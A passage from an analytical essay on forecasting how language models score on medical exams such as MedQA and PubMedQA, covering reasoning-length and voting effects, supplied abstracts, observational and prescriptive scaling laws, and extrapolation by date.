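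MedGemma 27B's 20-point gain from longer reasoning is probably too large to generalise from, because its direct score is suspiciously low. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the same model scored 92.0% on MedQA and 79.7% on a sample of MedMCQA. At those rates, it would score 59% on MIRAGE even if it got every question from the other tests wrong. The direct prompt may have stopped the model from reasoning as it was trained to, in which case part of the gain only restored its normal performance.

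Gains were smaller on 655 questions from Israeli examinations for medical residents, which are less likely to be in the training data. Forced reflection raised MedGemma 27B from 48.1% to 60.3%, but no model reached the 65% passing mark with any method. The general-purpose Gemma 3 4B reached 52.5% with at least 512 tokens of reasoning, while MedGemma 4B never exceeded 43.2%.

Longer reasoning also takes more compute. Because compute per token is proportional to model size, a 4-billion-parameter model can write about 1,000 tokens with the compute a 27-billion-parameter model needs for 150. (This ignores the compute for reading the question and rereading earlier reasoning.) With these token budgets, Gemma 3 scores about 49% on MIRAGE at the smaller size and 62% at the larger. When the models had to rely on their own knowledge, using the compute for a larger model gave better results than using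 it for longer reasoning.

Krajewski's group has fitted a law that covers both kinds of compute, though only for programming:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Here Q is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and α is negative in this version of the law. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute, and the fitted benefit was greater for models trained with more compute. The average error on held-out results was 2.8 points. A medical version would have to score a single final answer instead. The MIRAGE results suggest that it would still need a similar term, since voting helped the 27-billion-parameter models but did little or nothing for the smaller general ones.

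Taking a vote among different models is less useful. When Nananukul and Kejriwal combined the answers of 12 models, the majority answer was right on 88.0% of questions, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost.

### When the model can look up the evidence

Giving a model the relevant text further weakens the link between training compute and accuracy. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula ran PubMedQA with and without the abstract each question is based on. The margin is 2.9 points.

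| Accuracy (%) | No abstract, direct | Abstract, direct | Abstract, best method | Abstract, at least 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 43.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.2 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 33.4 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2 | 60.3 | 76.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.2 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 59.0 |

With the abstract and a short passage of reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter models did as well as the 27-billion-parameter ones, so a curve of accuracy against compute would be almost flat between these sizes. The ceiling on PubMedQA may partly explain this.

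Extra reasoning stopped helping early when the abstract was present. The best results came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning or a minimum of 128 to 256 tokens, and forcing the models to reach 1,024 lowered their scores by 7 to 13 points. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that the models revise answers they have already drawn correctly from the text. Voting did not cause this drop, probably because each line of reasoning is short and a few bad ones are outvoted.

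Without the abstract, longer reasoning raised MedGemma 27B's score from 43.3% to 50.0%. This is weak evidence of better medical reasoning, because a model that always answered "yes" would score about 55%. Gemma 3 27B's direct score of 21.2% is below random guessing among three answers, which suggests that it often chose "maybe" or gave no clear answer. The study tested reasoning only up to 1,024 tokens, far less than current reasoning models often write, so it can't show where longer reasoning stops helping a model that has no text to consult.

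The researchers supplied exactly the right abstract for every question, so the scores with abstracts are an upper limit for systems that search for evidence themselves. The same applies to the scores with the radiologist's notes in the tests by Wind and colleagues. An analyst forecasting the score of a model with a search tool would also have to forecast how often the tool finds the right page.

### Forecasts across developers

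A curve fitted to one model family is of little use for predicting another developer's model. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen instead fitted a single curve to public models from many developers, relating their benchmark scores to their training compute. The weakness of this approach is that developers get different performance from the same compute, as PaLM and Llama show.

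Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, allow for those differences. They start from the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on general tests such as MMLU, and find that a few underlying abilities account for most of the variation. One general factor explains nearly 80% of it, and three factors explain about 97%. With a single factor S, their method comes down to two equations:

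S = θ log C + ν

log(E / (1 − E)) = a + bS

E is the error rate on the test of interest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, and they differ between families. The constants a and b describe the test and are the same for every family.

To apply this to MedQA, a researcher would test existing models on it, calculate S for each from its general scores, and fit a and b. Ruan's group found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for most purposes. The researcher could then predict the MedQA score of any model with known general scores, even if its developer keeps its size and compute secret. Kim and Yoon found that a mathematics test tracks clinical performance almost as well as MedQA does, which suggests that a general factor would carry over to medicine fairly well.

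The approach has had some success with harder predictions. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also used models weaker than Llama 2 7B to predict how much step-by-step reasoning and self-consistency would help larger models. None of the tests was specifically medical, although MMLU includes medical subjects.

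A forecast from compute alone requires the model family's constants θ and ν, which can't be estimated for a family that doesn't exist yet. Within a family, S rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9, but most families have only three to five models, and a straight line often fits so few points well. If two families differ only in ν, the difference is equivalent to a constant multiple of compute, but if θ also differs, the multiple changes with scale, as in Davidson's example. Observational scaling laws can turn general scores into a medical forecast, but they can't predict how efficient the next generation will be.

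In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and good further training. They fit an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below at each level of compute. The curve reflects the best training recipes, so poorly trained models hardly affect it. They used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, and most of the models had further training after pre-training.

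At 10^24 FLOPs, the curve gives 56.3% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 42.4% on the science test GPQA and 53.9% on difficult mathematics problems. Models without further training came close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but were far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. None of the six tests is a medical exam, but if medical questions follow the same pattern, further training should improve scores less on short factual questions than on cases that need several steps of reasoning.

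The group fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The limit for mathematics kept rising, so more than the intended 2% of newer models exceeded the old curve.

A coverage error of 2 points means, for example, that 4% of new models beat the curve instead of 2%. It doesn't measure how far their accuracy was from the curve. Averaged over all six tests, the coverage error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute, so a small coverage error is easier to achieve than it sounds. Most of the periods were only three months long, and the group compared models only within the range of compute it had already observed. The results support using such a curve to judge what is possible today at a known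 scale, but they are weaker evidence about a larger model two years from now.

A medical version would be straightforward to build if enough models with known compute had been tested on the same exam under the same conditions. It would help a hospital or developer judge whether a small model could reach a required score, because it would show what good training has achieved at that scale. It would need regular refitting, especially for questions that depend on reasoning.

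### Forecasting by date

People have also forecast scores by judgment, without a compute formula. Before Chinchilla appeared, human forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022. They could not have predicted this from its training compute, because Gopher had used about as much and scored below 63.4%.

Extrapolating from past medical exam scores is no more reliable. The table combines the best 2026 results from Nananukul and Kejriwal with earlier results they list.

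| Accuracy (%) | Codex (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Best model tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.2 | 86.1 | 94.7 |
| MedMCQA | 59.7 | 73.7 | 83.8 |
| PubMedQA | 78.2 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

Extrapolating MedQA's gain of 26 points in one year would have predicted a perfect score in 2024. For PubMedQA, a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. Today a forecast of about 95% for the next leading model on MedQA would probably be close, whatever its training compute. It would not help anyone choose between models, because the four best models in the 2026 comparison are already within a point of each other.
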